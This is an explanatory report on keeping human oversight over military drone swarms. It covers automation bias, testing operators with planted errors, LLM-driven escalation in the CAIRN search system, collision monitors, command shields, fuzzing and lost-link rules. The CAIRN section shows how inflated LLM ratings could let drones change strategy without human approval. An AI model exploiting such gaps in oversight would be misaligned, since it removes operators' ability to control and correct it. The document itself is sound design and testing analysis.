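Predictions can come from a formal model, a mathematical description of the mission from which software calculates the probability of each outcome. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, tested such predictions with 60 people who ran a simulated parcel service. Each had six minutes and a budget of £2,000 to make 40 deliveries, and could add or remove drones, keeping between 4 and 10 in use. In one of two sessions, the screen also showed a predicted finish time, when the calculated chance of success reached 99%, and how adding or removing a drone would change it.

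With the prediction, people completed an average of 39.55 deliveries instead of 38.80 and finished in 314 seconds instead of 329. Both effects are moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the typical spread between participants) of about 0.5 for deliveries and 0.4 for time. Workload and cost per delivery hardly changed. People already completed 97% of the deliveries without the prediction, so there was little room for improvement.

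A delivery is complete once the drone reaches a known point, and nobody has to decide whether a figure at a fence is a guard. Nobody in the simulation tried to mislead the drones, and the researchers had removed unexpected drone losses from the model to spare participants stress. In combat, an enemy can change the rates on which a forecast depends by jamming radios or shooting drones down. The experiment also did not test what people do when the forecast is wrong. For the patrol, the results support predicting routine matters such as battery life and gaps in coverage, but not what a stranger will do next.

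### Why people accept wrong advice

Automation bias can look like good teamwork, because the operator agrees with software that is usually right. In one mission that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recorded, a drone misidentified an object as a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven people with drone experience accepted that someone was there. The online workers answered 23% of questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a mission in which the drone was right.

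The researchers concluded that explanations make automation bias worse. That may be true, but they showed no mission without an explanation for comparison. Poor video could also be the cause, since many of those who watched the false detection said they had trouble recognising objects in the video. The patrol's display can help by showing each label next to the image that produced it. When two events happened at once, only about 20% of the online workers reported checking the video from both drones.

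Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied how knowledge of AI affects this tendency. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person saw ten aircraft, each for seven or ten seconds, and decided whether each was friendly or hostile. They usually then saw a suggestion, which the survey attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After suggestions from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers an estimated 20% of the time. The estimate was 25% for those with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

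Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because some of the suggestions were correct. Few people at the top of the scale were real experts, since only 25 people fully answered both knowledge questions. The survey compared different people without training anyone, so it does not prove that a short course on AI would make operators more trusting. The result is still a good reason to test operators both before and after such a course.

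Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for the junior military personnel who would do this job, because there is no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. The Patriot crews' training suggests that they might differ. A survey of civilians would not capture the effects of such training, so a base needs results from its own operators.

Studies of automation bias often contradict one another. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 experiments and attributes this to vague descriptions of tasks, artificial settings and too few participants from the intended profession. Participants' expertise matters because experts in the subject can often judge the raw data themselves and rely less on explanations. The seven people in the drone study were experts in flying or developing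 drones, which does not necessarily make them practised at recognising people in aerial video or good at judging target reports.

The stakes could also affect how carefully operators check reports. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people checked advice more carefully when mistakes took more from their cash bonus. On the patrol, however, a mistake could kill someone, because approving a false report endangers the guards and rejecting a true one may let an attacker through. An operator who is more afraid of rejecting a true report will approve doubtful ones to be safe, so higher stakes do not guarantee more careful checking.

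Operators can also trust a team too little. Parnell, Fischer and colleagues, in *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, describe a "pull-down effect" from earlier research, in which one faulty component lowers people's reliance on the whole system. A study of realistic missions with several drones found evidence of it. If one drone in a team of eight has a dirty lens and keeps reporting shadows as people, the operator may begin to dismiss reports from the other seven.

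When one drone in a team of eight makes a detection error, the operator is right to doubt the others only if they share the fault. A flaw in the shared recognition software affects all eight drones, whereas a dirty lens affects only one. The display should therefore show whether a fault is local or shared, and engineers should be able to disable one drone's detections without grounding the team.

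### What an approval proves

Suppose the patrol's software raises 1,000 alerts over several weeks and 50 of them are wrong. An attentive operator who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 through, while one who defers to the software and catches 30% lets 35 through. If neither rejects any correct alerts, the first approves 960 alerts and the second approves 985. In both cases, the log records a person's approval for every report that went out.

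The approval rates, 96% and 98.5%, barely differ. Someone who rejected 40 alerts at random would have the same 96% rate as the attentive operator, but would catch only about two errors and let 48 through. Assessing whether an operator exercised judgement therefore requires checking which alerts they rejected, because an approval shows only that someone pressed the button.

Operators are in the loop when they must approve each action individually, and on the loop when they can veto an action within a time limit. These are levels 5 and 6 on a ten-level scale of automation that Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce. If the operator doesn't answer an alert, the action proceeds under the veto arrangement but not under individual approval.

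In the queue model for the quiet patrol, with eight drones, about 40% of requests wait more than 30 seconds before the operator opens them. If target reports went out unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds, about 20 of the 50 wrong reports would go out before anyone had looked at them. The attentive operator would miss another six of the remaining 30, so at least 26 wrong reports would get through, compared with 10 under individual approval. However, under individual approval, correct reports wait in the same queue and reach the guards late.

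A third option is to approve a bounded set of actions in advance. For example, the operator could allow up to two drones to follow anyone within 50 metres of the north-east fence for the next ten minutes, provided that neighbouring drones cover the gaps they leave. This takes one decision instead of many, and the operator can make it before the workload rises. But the operator has to judge the worst that could happen within those bounds, because nobody will check each case, and a drone would follow a deer if the software mistook it for a person.

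For the patrol, the operator can give drones advance approval to follow people, since the worst result is a wasted flight. Routine swaps when a battery runs low can go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, because waiting for an answer could do more harm than a poor choice. The operator still needs to approve each target report individually, because a report can be impossible to take back.

### How CAIRN decides when to ask

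A designer can have the software decide case by case which actions need approval, rather than fixing the list in advance. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents the most fully described example, CAIRN, a system for drones searching for missing people. CAIRN keeps a probability for each of five search strategies, such as searching the surrounding region, the trails or the waterways. When a drone finds a possible clue, a large language model (LLM) assesses how relevant it is and what it implies for the search.

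CAIRN converts ratings of high, medium and low into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. In the published example, half of a clue's weight w comes from its relevance, a quarter from confidence in recognising the object and a quarter from confidence in interpreting it. If the clue supports a strategy with probability p, the new probability is:

(1 + w)p / (1 + wp)

Suppose region search stands at 65% and waterways at 12%, and a drone finds the missing child's red hat in a lake. If every rating is high, w is 0.8 and waterways rises to 0.216/1.096, or about 20%. Region search falls to 59% but still leads.

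Several checks then determine whether a person has to decide. One uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. For five strategies, it ranges from 0 bits, when one is certain, to 2.32 bits, when all are equally likely. The starting probabilities here have an entropy of about 1.6 bits, which CAIRN treats as low. When entropy is low, drones may act within the leading strategy or switch to it, but need approval to leave it, so the decision about the hat in the lake goes to the operator. When entropy is high, drones may switch between any strategies with probabilities close to the highest and only have to notify the operator.

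Another check weighs the time and resources an action would take against its likely benefit. A two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree needs no approval, but a detour that takes much more must wait for approval from a person or the central planner. Three other LLM agents check the plan for safety, ethical and regulatory problems, and pass it to the operator if their findings differ. Hard limits on altitude, range, battery and permitted areas apply regardless of the language model's output.

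The entropy rule gives the drones more freedom when uncertainty is higher. That makes sense in a search, because if four strategies look equally good, choosing the wrong one wastes little more than time. The same rule would be dangerous for identifying people. If "guard", "walker" and "intruder" were equally likely, the software should refer the decision to the operator.

A worse problem is software that is confident but wrong. Most of the ratings come from the LLM, which can be unreliable. When Cleland-Huang and colleagues told it that a missing cyclist rode a red bicycle and asked twice whether a blue one was relevant, it answered yes once and no once. If three irrelevant objects each receive high ratings in favour of waterways, and nobody rejects them, the waterway strategy rises from 12% to 44% and overtakes region search at 41%. The drones can then switch to the waterways without approval.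 Repeated reports of one object could have the same effect.

The other checks offer limited protection. The three advisory agents also run on language models, so they may make the same mistake. The hard limits would keep a drone inside its area but would not stop it from following the wrong person. The researchers tested CAIRN in simulation with 20 clues and set many of its numbers by their own judgement. They report that it behaved as expected, but not how often it failed to ask for help when it should have. Each LLM stage took 30 to 45 seconds with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so five stages took at least two and a half minutes. Newer models may be faster, but the patrol allows one minute for an identification.

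A base that adopts this kind of design should have two rules that do not depend on the software's confidence. Actions with serious consequences, including every target report, should go to a person. The software should also refer a random sample of its confident decisions to a person. If 20 of 1,000 confident decisions are wrong, a random tenth has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. The sample would show engineers that the software is overconfident, though it would not stop most of the errors.

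### Tests that show oversight is failing

The most direct way to measure an operator's judgement is to plant errors, which are deliberately wrong alerts such as the mislabelled guard in the patrol's handover tests. The screen must show enough information to reveal each error, because otherwise the operator may miss it for lack of information rather than poor judgement. For the mislabelled guard, the map must show the guard's position. A report about a person who has already walked away is another suitable error. Evaluators must also count the correct alerts the operator rejects, since an operator who rejected every alert would catch every error.

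Errors should be about as rare in the test as in service, because people look harder when many alerts are wrong. If one alert in 20 is wrong, a test with 50 errors needs 1,000 alerts. At 20 seconds each, that takes about five and a half hours, which the base can spread over several shifts. If an operator catches 40 of the 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 67% to 89%. Catching 8 of 10 is also 80%, but the interval is about 49% to 94%. The base should run these tests in simulation. If it ever plants errors during a live patrol, the software must prevent them from reaching the armed unit, and the evaluators must stop the test when a real alarm occurs.

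Approval times can help show when operators approve requests without checking them properly. If trained people need at least six seconds to compare the image with the guards' positions, an operator who approves in two seconds has skipped part of the check. A falling average approval time is not necessarily a problem, because some of the transparency experiments found that a good display can speed up decisions without making them worse. Evaluators should look for approvals below the minimum reading time, and check whether they become more common late in a shift or when the queue is long. A compulsory delay before approval would remove these fast approvals from the log, but it would not ensure that operators look at the image.

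Rejection rates are the hardest measure to interpret, although they are the easiest to collect. If the attentive operator's rate in the example falls from 4% of alerts to 1%, either the software has improved or the operator has stopped checking. Testing whether the operator catches deliberately planted errors can show which. Small samples can also mislead. An operator who rejects 4% of alerts on average has about a one in five chance of rejecting none of 40, but less than a one in 50 chance of rejecting none of 100. A sharp rise in the rate deserves the same attention as a fall, because one bad camera may have made the operator distrust the whole drone team.

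The commander should decide before the tests what happens if an operator fails. If an operator catches too few planted errors, the patrol can keep flying and calling the guards, but it should not send a report to the armed unit unless a second person has checked it or the operator has passed a new test. If several operators miss the same error, the display is the more likely cause, and retraining them would not fix the problem for the next shift.

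## Keeping drones from endangering one another

Some dangers develop too quickly for a person to intervene. Two patrol drones flying towards each other, each at 15 metres per second, close a gap of 60 metres in two seconds, so an operator who takes six seconds to notice and react is too late. The drones' own software has to keep them apart, and the base has to check in advance that the software can do this.

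### How much room two drones need

Suppose each drone takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It flies 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres before it starts to brake and 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres while braking, or 30 metres in all. The other drone needs as much, so the two must start braking at least 60 metres apart. For speed v, reaction time t and braking rate a, the formula is:

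gap = 2 × (vt + v²/2a)

If the warning takes one more second to arrive, each drone flies another 15 metres and the required gap grows to 90 metres. If each drone's satellite position can also be wrong by 5 metres, the two may be 10 metres closer than their software calculates, so the gap must be 100 metres. Speed matters most, because braking distance grows with its square. At half the speed, the basic gap falls from 60 metres to just under 19, so the patrol should slow its drones wherever their stretches meet. The formula assumes that the drones can stop and hover, whereas a fixed-wing drone has to turn or climb.

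An avoidance move that is safe for two drones can be unsafe for a third. Suppose drones 2 and 3 meet head-on and both turn right to avoid each other. If drone 4 is flying alongside drone 2 on its right, drone 2 turns into drone 4's path. Drone 4 then has to swerve, perhaps across the boundary or towards drone 5. Eight drones form 28 pairs, and software that checks each pair separately may find a safe move for every pair without finding a set of moves that works for the whole team. One remedy is for each drone to reserve a block of airspace before entering it and to keep its avoidance moves inside that block. Another is to fly neighbouring drones at different heights, though the higher ones will see less detail.

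### A monitor that can overrule the software

Route-planning software is often too complex to verify completely. Run-time assurance addresses this by adding a simple, verified monitor that overrides the software when it is about to break a safety limit. On the patrol, the planner would propose the drone's next movement, and the monitor would predict where that movement could put the drone and its neighbours. If they could still stop in time, the movement would go ahead. Otherwise, a verified fallback, such as braking to a hover, would take over until the gap was safe again.

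The monitor has to act while the fallback can still work. Suppose two drones are 62 metres apart and closing, and the planner proposes to carry on for another tenth of a second. That would reduce the gap to 59 metres, which is too short for braking to prevent a collision, so the monitor has to step in now even though no collision is imminent.

With this design, engineers have to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them. Their proof still depends on their assumptions about the drones. If a real drone brakes more slowly in a tailwind than the modelled one, or its position estimate is wrong by more than the safety margin, the monitor can approve a movement that causes a collision.

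*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes an outdoor test of a collision monitor on eight small drones. Each drone repeatedly calculated a box containing the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for satellite positioning error, and broadcast it to the others. A drone that received a box overlapping its own took avoiding action. Each check took about half a second, most of it spent broadcasting.

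Four seconds of warning would be enough for the patrol's head-on case. Each drone could travel 60 metres in that time, so their boxes would meet when the drones were 120 metres apart. If one check just missed the overlap, the next would detect it about a second later, when the drones were roughly 90 metres apart. Braking would use 45 of those metres, leaving 45.

The swarm avoided all collisions, but only six of the flights involved all eight drones. Even if one in four eight-drone flights ended in a collision, there would still be about an 18% chance of completing six without one. Even this much evidence is unusual. Of 330 research papers on swarms that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, 8% reported any outdoor experiment and 1% reported one with more than three drones.

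### Checking the operator's commands

People can also give unsafe orders, especially when they are busy or do not know exactly how the software will carry them out. A shield is a form of run-time assurance that checks each command against a set of rules and replaces any that would make a violation unavoidable. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a shield for a surveillance drone that flies between numbered waypoints. Among other rules, the drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps and reach its landing site within ten steps of a low-battery signal. Because the shield treats the operator and the planning software as one source of commands, it catches an unsafe waypoint whether the operator chose it, the planner miscalculated it or the radio link corrupted it.

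In their example, the operator orders the drone to watch waypoint 12, inside the restricted zone. The planner sends it there and commands it to stay, but the shield moves it on to waypoint 15 to obey the two-step rule. The planner continues to plan as if the drone were at 12. When the operator next asks for waypoint 13, the planner sends a command that would work from 12 but not from 15, so the shield has to change that command too. A new order can arrive before the drone reaches the position used in the plan, so a single override can lead to an endless series of overrides.

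No shield can guarantee that this will end within a fixed number of steps, because the timing depends on what the operator does next. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues instead propose a shield that lets the drone catch up as soon as the commands allow, for example when the operator keeps it at one waypoint for a while. On the patrol, engineers should also send the drone's true position to the planner after every override. The operator's screen should show the order, what the drone is doing instead and which rule caused the change, so that the operator isn't mistaken about where the drone is.

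*A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (Nelson, Alrajeh and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats every command, whether spoken, gestured or clicked, as a request. The software interprets the request and checks the resulting path against the terrain, other drones and the aircraft's limits. If the path is unsafe, the software shortens it until it is safe or refuses the request. It keeps checking during the flight and can make the drone stop and hover. It also refuses requests when its information about neighbouring drones is too old. That check would matter on the patrol, where a neighbour whose last position report is two seconds old could be 30 metres from where the map shows it.

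Their early prototype pairs one operator with one simulated drone, limits each movement to one metre, and does not yet account for wind, satellite drift or radio delay.

Software can refuse a person's order without weakening human control if the commander sets the rules for refusal and the operator can see when they apply. The order to stop needs the most care, because a drone that stops abruptly may be in another drone's path. The software should therefore be allowed to choose how the drone stops, but never to ignore the order.

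### False alarms and conflicting fallbacks

A cautious monitor will sometimes intervene when there is no danger. Suppose a patrol drone flies 60 metres diagonally across the map grid in four seconds. A box drawn around that path along the grid lines measures 42 metres by 42. A second drone flying parallel to the first, 20 metres to one side, would enter the box and trigger an alarm, although the two would never meet. More computing time can reduce these false alarms. In one comparison by Phillips and colleagues, a calculation limited to 0.001 seconds predicted a possible collision between two drones, while one limited to 0.05 seconds found none.

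Small error rates add up because the software checks so often. If it compares all 28 pairs twice a second, it makes about 1.6 million comparisons in an eight-hour shift. One false alarm in 100,000 comparisons would cause about 16 needless manoeuvres, each of which takes a camera off its stretch and may move the drone towards a neighbour. Engineers should try to reduce false alarms with better predictions before making the monitor less sensitive, because a less sensitive monitor will also miss more real conflicts.

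Fallbacks can also conflict. Suppose drone 3 is following 20 metres behind drone 2, which suddenly brakes to a hover. If drone 3 starts braking half a second later, the delay uses up 7.5 metres of the gap. If the warning takes another second to arrive, the delay uses up 22.5 metres and drone 3 hits drone 2. Whether this fallback is safe therefore depends on how quickly the radio delivers the warning. If all eight drones respond to a storm warning by flying home, they converge on one landing area. A drone's fallback for lost radio contact must also be compatible with its neighbours' fallbacks.

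Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe two functions in a single self-driving car that each worked on their own but interfered with each other. One slowed the car when it strayed from its path and came close to an obstacle. The other protected the steering by limiting how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray, so the first function slowed it down, which limited the steering even more. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of a junction.

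### When the whole group goes wrong

Drones that stay well apart can still fail as a team, for example when a task keeps passing back and forth between them. Suppose an alarm sounds halfway between drones 4 and 5, whose scores for the task are 7.0 and 6.9. Drone 4 sets off, a gust lowers its score to 6.8, and drone 5 takes over. A moment later the wind changes and the task goes back to drone 4. Both drones have left their stretches and neither has reached the alarm. A simple fix is to let a drone take over only if its score is at least 20% higher, though this sometimes keeps a slightly worse drone on the task. Evaluators can count how often each alarm passes between drones.

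Task allocation can also leave gaps. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues found a search algorithm that kept assigning tasks to crashed drones, then waited indefinitely for them to finish. It also gave drones with no tasks left no reason to stay with the group, so they could drift off the map. On the patrol, drones could be required to renew their claim to a task every ten seconds, so that an alarm assigned to a crashed drone would soon pass to another. That would fix the first fault but would not guarantee continued coverage. According to *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026), existing coverage methods mainly optimise sensing and flight paths, without formal guarantees of persistent coverage.

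Unlike the three guards' mistaken label, which misled the operator, a mistaken position can mislead the other drones directly and cause physical damage. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, showed in simulation that a small position error in one drone can make a healthy drone crash while the faulty one stays clear. An investigator who examined only the wreck would therefore not find the fault. Many swarm algorithms add together a pull towards the destination, a push away from obstacles and a pull that keeps the group in formation. If a neighbour appears to have moved, the formation pull can outweigh the push away from an obstacle.

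The underlying mistake is to let collision avoidance compete with other goals. A monitor that can veto the final command would stop a drone from flying into a mapped building, however strongly formation control pulled it that way. It would protect less well against collisions with other drones, because it gets their positions from the same messages. To prevent those collisions, the drones need an independent measurement, such as a camera or a radio signal that gives the distance between them.

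Some group rules are simple enough to monitor in flight. *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata* (2025) gives the example of requiring a drone cut off from the rest to reconnect to another drone or a ground station within one second. The patrol's four-minute coverage limit is another, but a monitor on one drone could not check it alone because it would need data from all eight cameras.

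### What model checking can prove

Tests sample what a team might do, while model checking examines every state that a mathematical model of the team can reach. It either proves that a rule holds in all of those states or produces a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks the rule. For the patrol, it could prove that two drones never hold the same alarm while the network connects them, or show the exact order of messages that leads both to hold it.

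The number of states limits what model checking can cover. If each drone can be in one of ten modes, such as "patrolling" or "charging", a team of eight has 10⁸ (100 million) possible combinations. If each drone can also be in any of 100 places, it has 1,000 possible states and the team has 10²⁴, far too many to examine one by one. Published examples are often small. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025), for instance, models three drones attacking one target under ground control.

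Engineers can reduce the number of combinations they have to check by counting how many drones are in each mode and ignoring which ones they are. For eight identical drones with ten possible modes each, this leaves 24,310 combinations instead of 100 million. The counts are enough to check that at least five drones are always patrolling, but not to tell whether the other three are neighbours, which would leave a long stretch of fence unwatched.

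Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, used this kind of counting for five robots fetching items in a small cloakroom. One rule was that no robot may enter the area in front of the fire exit. The model checker found a sequence that broke the rule at the 11th step. In five 200-second trials with real robots, a robot was in the forbidden area for an average of 73 seconds, compared with 46 in the researchers' detailed simulation.

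The model also showed that the robots in the simpler of two simulations spent more time avoiding obstacles and one another than doing their tasks, a behaviour nobody had set out to forbid. A drone team that behaved this way would have no collisions, so it would look safe to anyone who counted only crashes.

### What AERoS asks for

Engineers call behaviour emergent when it arises from interactions among members of a swarm rather than from direct programming. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives guidance on showing that such behaviour is safe. Its six stages run from defining the scope and safety requirements, through choosing data and designing the behaviour, to verification and deployment. Its central demand is that the requirements cover the whole swarm and state how much harm is tolerable when some members are faulty.

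The cloakroom example requires that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery area, and that serious collisions rise by less than 0.1% if communication fails completely in 10% of the swarm. Developers choose a suitable method to check each requirement, such as physical tests or simulation for a broken motor and a probabilistic model for robots that get stuck. They also log how real use may differ from the tests.

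Percentages suit large swarms better than a team of eight, in which 10% is less than one drone. The patrol's requirement should specify a number of drones: *With any two drones out of service, no stretch of the perimeter shall go unwatched for more than four minutes unless the operator agrees.* The remaining six drones need the full four minutes to pass every point, so sending one to an alarm would break the limit. The base would have to accept a longer gap, keep a spare drone ready or send a guard.

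AERoS requires suitable evidence but cannot specify how much is enough, and its developers had not yet worked through a complete example. It also doesn't cover robots that learn, for which its developers recommend separate guidance on machine learning. The patrol would need both AERoS and that guidance, since its recognition software was trained on images.

### Searching for failures automatically

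Nobody can think of every combination of positions, delays and faults that might disrupt a drone team, so fuzzing automates the search. A program runs a simulated mission many times, varies the conditions, and uses the results to choose variations more likely to cause a failure.

SwarmFlawFinder, the tool behind the crashed-drone discovery, disturbed simulated teams of 4 to 15 drones and found 42 logic flaws in four algorithms. The developers acknowledged all of them. In one algorithm, drones were so sensitive to outside objects that they hit neighbouring drones while avoiding those objects. Jung and colleagues wrote fixes and repeated the tests. Each fix worked alone, but two conflicted when combined, and the researchers had to adjust the settings of those fixes by hand.

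Later tools find more flaws. *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores how far the whole team is from breaking its rules and steers the search towards the lowest scores. On three algorithms, the better of its two methods found 25, 9 and 7 distinct flaws, compared with 20, 5 and 2 for SwarmFlawFinder. Yao and colleagues improved their earlier tool, SwarmFuzz, which looks for failures that one drone's false position can cause. Its success rate rose from 48.8% to 60.2% on one algorithm and from zero to 86.5% on another.

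In one algorithm that Zhou and colleagues tested, the share of failures that were collisions between drones rose from 10% with four drones to 34% with six and 68% with eight. The software could not satisfy all the separation rules at once when more drones had to avoid one another. Another algorithm showed no steady rise. A base that has tested four drones should repeat the tests with eight, because it cannot know in advance whether its algorithm will show this rise.

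These success rates do not predict how often a patrol would fail, because the tools are designed to introduce disturbances. Without any disturbance, only one to three of every 50 missions failed. The algorithms were also research code, and one had no mechanism to stop drones from hitting each other. A military product may be better, but a buyer should ask for the results of a similar search.

The failures a search finds depend on how it scores them. RSFuzz missed the stalled missions that SwarmFlawFinder had found in one algorithm, because RSFuzz's score favoured crashes and the drones crashed before they could stall. For the patrol, the score should include unwatched stretches and alarms that nobody reaches. Even if a search finds no failures, there may be some that a different search or score would find.

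### Central or distributed control

The choice between central and distributed coordination affects both safety and oversight. In *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center argue for central control in missions where failure could cost lives. They argue that an operator can understand and correct one central plan more easily than the combined effect of many local decisions. Central software can also give the same output for the same inputs, which makes it easier to test, and it has all the information it needs to explain a decision.

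The usual objection to central control is that the central computer is a single point of failure, which is why Yao and colleagues call centralised algorithms less resilient. Phillips and colleagues abandoned centralised collision checks because their drones' small radios made the checks too unreliable. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich answer that a backup command computer and a network with several routes can deal with the weakness, and they conclude that central control with these backups performs best on every measure. Yet in their own comparison they rate central control with backups "medium" for fault tolerance and robust communication, and distributed control "high" for both. The ratings summarise trends in other studies and do not come from an experiment.

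A backup command computer also takes time to start. If it needs five seconds, two drones approaching each other at a combined 30 metres per second will be 150 metres closer by the time it is running. If jamming cuts the link between the main computer and the backup, both may start issuing commands. These are good reasons to run collision avoidance on board each drone, where the delay is shortest and a server failure cannot disable it.

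The argument for central control is much stronger for decisions that take minutes and that a person should understand, such as which stretch to leave unwatched. The patrol could therefore plan its tasks centrally while the network works, let the drones bid for tasks among themselves when it does not, and always have each drone keep its own distance from the others. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich rate such hybrids low for human oversight. That rating is fair for designs in which nobody can tell who decided what, but a display showing whether the server or the drones assigned each task would solve much of this problem. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also accept that people can set limits in advance for a distributed team, which is how the commander already controls most of what the patrol does.

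### Drones from other units and allies

The other unit's drones share the patrol's airspace, and their software may avoid collisions differently. Two drones that meet head-on separate if both turn right, but if one turns right and the other left, they move to the same side and may still collide. Braking alone does not help against a drone that holds its course, because the other drone flies 52.5 metres in the 3.5 seconds the patrol's drone needs to react and stop, and then keeps approaching.

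Drone teams cannot simply adopt collision-avoidance systems from civil aviation. TCAS II, used on crewed airliners, gives pilots instructions to climb or descend, and ACAS Xu is a newer system for uncrewed aircraft. Phillips and colleagues point out that both are designed to keep aircraft far apart, so drones flying close together would set off constant false alarms. If one unit used such a system and the other flew in tight formation, the second unit's normal flying would register as an emergency in the first unit's system.

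Units also have to recognise each other's drones and report positions in the same way. Suppose the base stands 200 metres above sea level. If one unit reports a drone at 100 metres above the ground and the other reports one at 300 metres above sea level, the two drones are at the same height, but someone comparing the reports could think they are 200 metres apart. The units' clocks must also agree, because a one-second difference puts a drone flying at 15 metres per second 15 metres from its reported position. A drone that sends no identification may be broken, jammed or keeping radio silence, so the patrol should simply keep clear of it.

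Different types of drone in a mixed team may be unable to communicate with each other. *STL-GO* (2025) describes a simulated surveillance team in which only drones of the same category can communicate. A monitor checks whether every drone within a mile of a chosen drone can sense or communicate with it. The two units at the base could adopt a similar rule and keep any drone that fails it out of shared airspace.

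The safest airspace rule is one that works without messages between units. If each unit has its own block of airspace, a patrol drone that starts to react 35 metres before the boundary has 30 metres to stop and 5 metres for position error. If the other unit's drones also leave enough room for stopping and errors, drones on opposite sides cannot collide, even if neither unit knows where the other's drones are. When a drone has to cross the boundary, the units can agree on a time and a height, and the receiving unit can clear the route.

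Before sharing a block, the units should test both systems together, first in simulation and then with real drones. The trials should include late messages, missing identification and encounters among three drones, two from one unit and one from the other. The units should set the minimum distance beforehand and count every breach, even those without a collision. Each unit should stay in its own block until the trials show that the two kinds of avoidance software work together.

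## Deciding what drones may do when contact is lost

Software on board can keep a drone clear of its neighbours, but the drone can't get instructions from its operator once the radio fails. Engineers call this lost link. The usual causes in peacetime are hills, distance or a broken aerial, but in war an enemy causes it on purpose and picks the moment, so the base has to plan for it as a normal part of a mission. A US military safety briefing published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, lists lost communications among the hazards of uncrewed systems, along with unsafe returns to base and an enemy jamming or taking control of the aircraft.

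When a drone loses its radio link, nobody can intervene, so functions with a human on the loop run unsupervised even though the software hasn't changed. Functions with a human in the loop wait for an approval that can't arrive. The commander therefore has to decide before take-off what each function will do if contact is lost.

A link can also fail in only one direction. If video still arrives but orders do not get through, the operator may watch a drone and believe they control it. Each drone should send back the number of the last order it received, so that the screen can show when it has missed an order.

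The drones also need a rule for deciding when they have lost contact. Suppose the base sends each drone a short message every second, and one in five goes missing at random. A drone that declares a lost link after three missing messages in a row will be wrong about 23 times an hour. If it waits for ten missing messages in a row, false alarms almost disappear, but at 15 metres per second it flies 150 metres before it reacts.

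### One drone, half the team or all of it

Losing contact with one drone is the easiest case, because the other seven know which stretch it was covering. Lockheed Martin's *T-REX Demo* reports that a defensive formation of drones remained effective after two of them temporarily lost connectivity. A relay can prevent some losses of contact. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes one drone that passed messages to others at longer range. If the patrol used one of its eight drones as a relay, the other seven would pass each point of the perimeter about every three minutes and 26 seconds instead of every three minutes. Losing one more would bring the patrol to its four-minute limit.

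If jamming splits the team into two groups of four, each group may conclude that the other four drones have crashed. Both groups then spread out over the whole perimeter and fly the same stretches without exchanging positions. If the operator can reach only drones 1 to 4 and corrects a label from "likely intruder" to "guard", drones 5 to 8 keep the old label. A safer rule is to keep each group on its own stretches for a fixed time and let only the group in touch with the operator change the plan.

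When all eight drones lose contact with the operator, they may still be able to communicate with one another. They can keep dividing up alarms and look well controlled to anyone watching from the ground, but each decision takes them further from the situation the operator last saw. The rule that no stretch may go unwatched for more than four minutes "unless the operator agrees" must apply without exception during the outage, because the operator can't approve one.

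### Return, land, hold or carry on

Returning home saves the aircraft and ends the unsupervised flight. But an enemy who jams the radio can follow the drones to their landing site, and perhaps to the operator. Eight drones that return together also crowd the air above the site. If each landing takes 40 seconds, the last drone waits 280 seconds and needs enough battery for the wait. Jamming also helps an intruder cross the fence, because it sends all eight cameras away. Separate routes, different heights and a second landing site reduce the crowding but leave the perimeter unwatched.

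A drone that lands where it is can't fly anywhere it shouldn't. However, it may land on a road or a crowd, and an enemy may recover it along with its stored images and encryption keys. Landing on the spot makes sense mainly for a drone that can no longer navigate, or over ground that people have chosen in advance.

Holding position gives the link time to recover and keeps the drone's position predictable for nearby drones, but it uses up the battery and gives an enemy a stationary target. A drone that holds inside the jammed area may never regain contact, so it should first fly back to the last place where its link was good. A fixed-wing drone has to circle to hold position, which takes more room.

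When a camera drone loses contact, continuing to observe is often the best choice for a few minutes, since the recording may be useful later. But the operator can't watch the fence through that drone in the meantime, so the four-minute limit should run from the operator's last view of the stretch, even if the drone is still recording. The drone may also be following an outdated order. Suppose drone 3 loses contact at 01:58, and at 02:00 the commander closes the north side for a medical helicopter. Drone 3 continues its normal patrol in the helicopter's path. Permission to use airspace therefore needs an end time, and the helicopter's crew needs to know which drones have not confirmed the closure.

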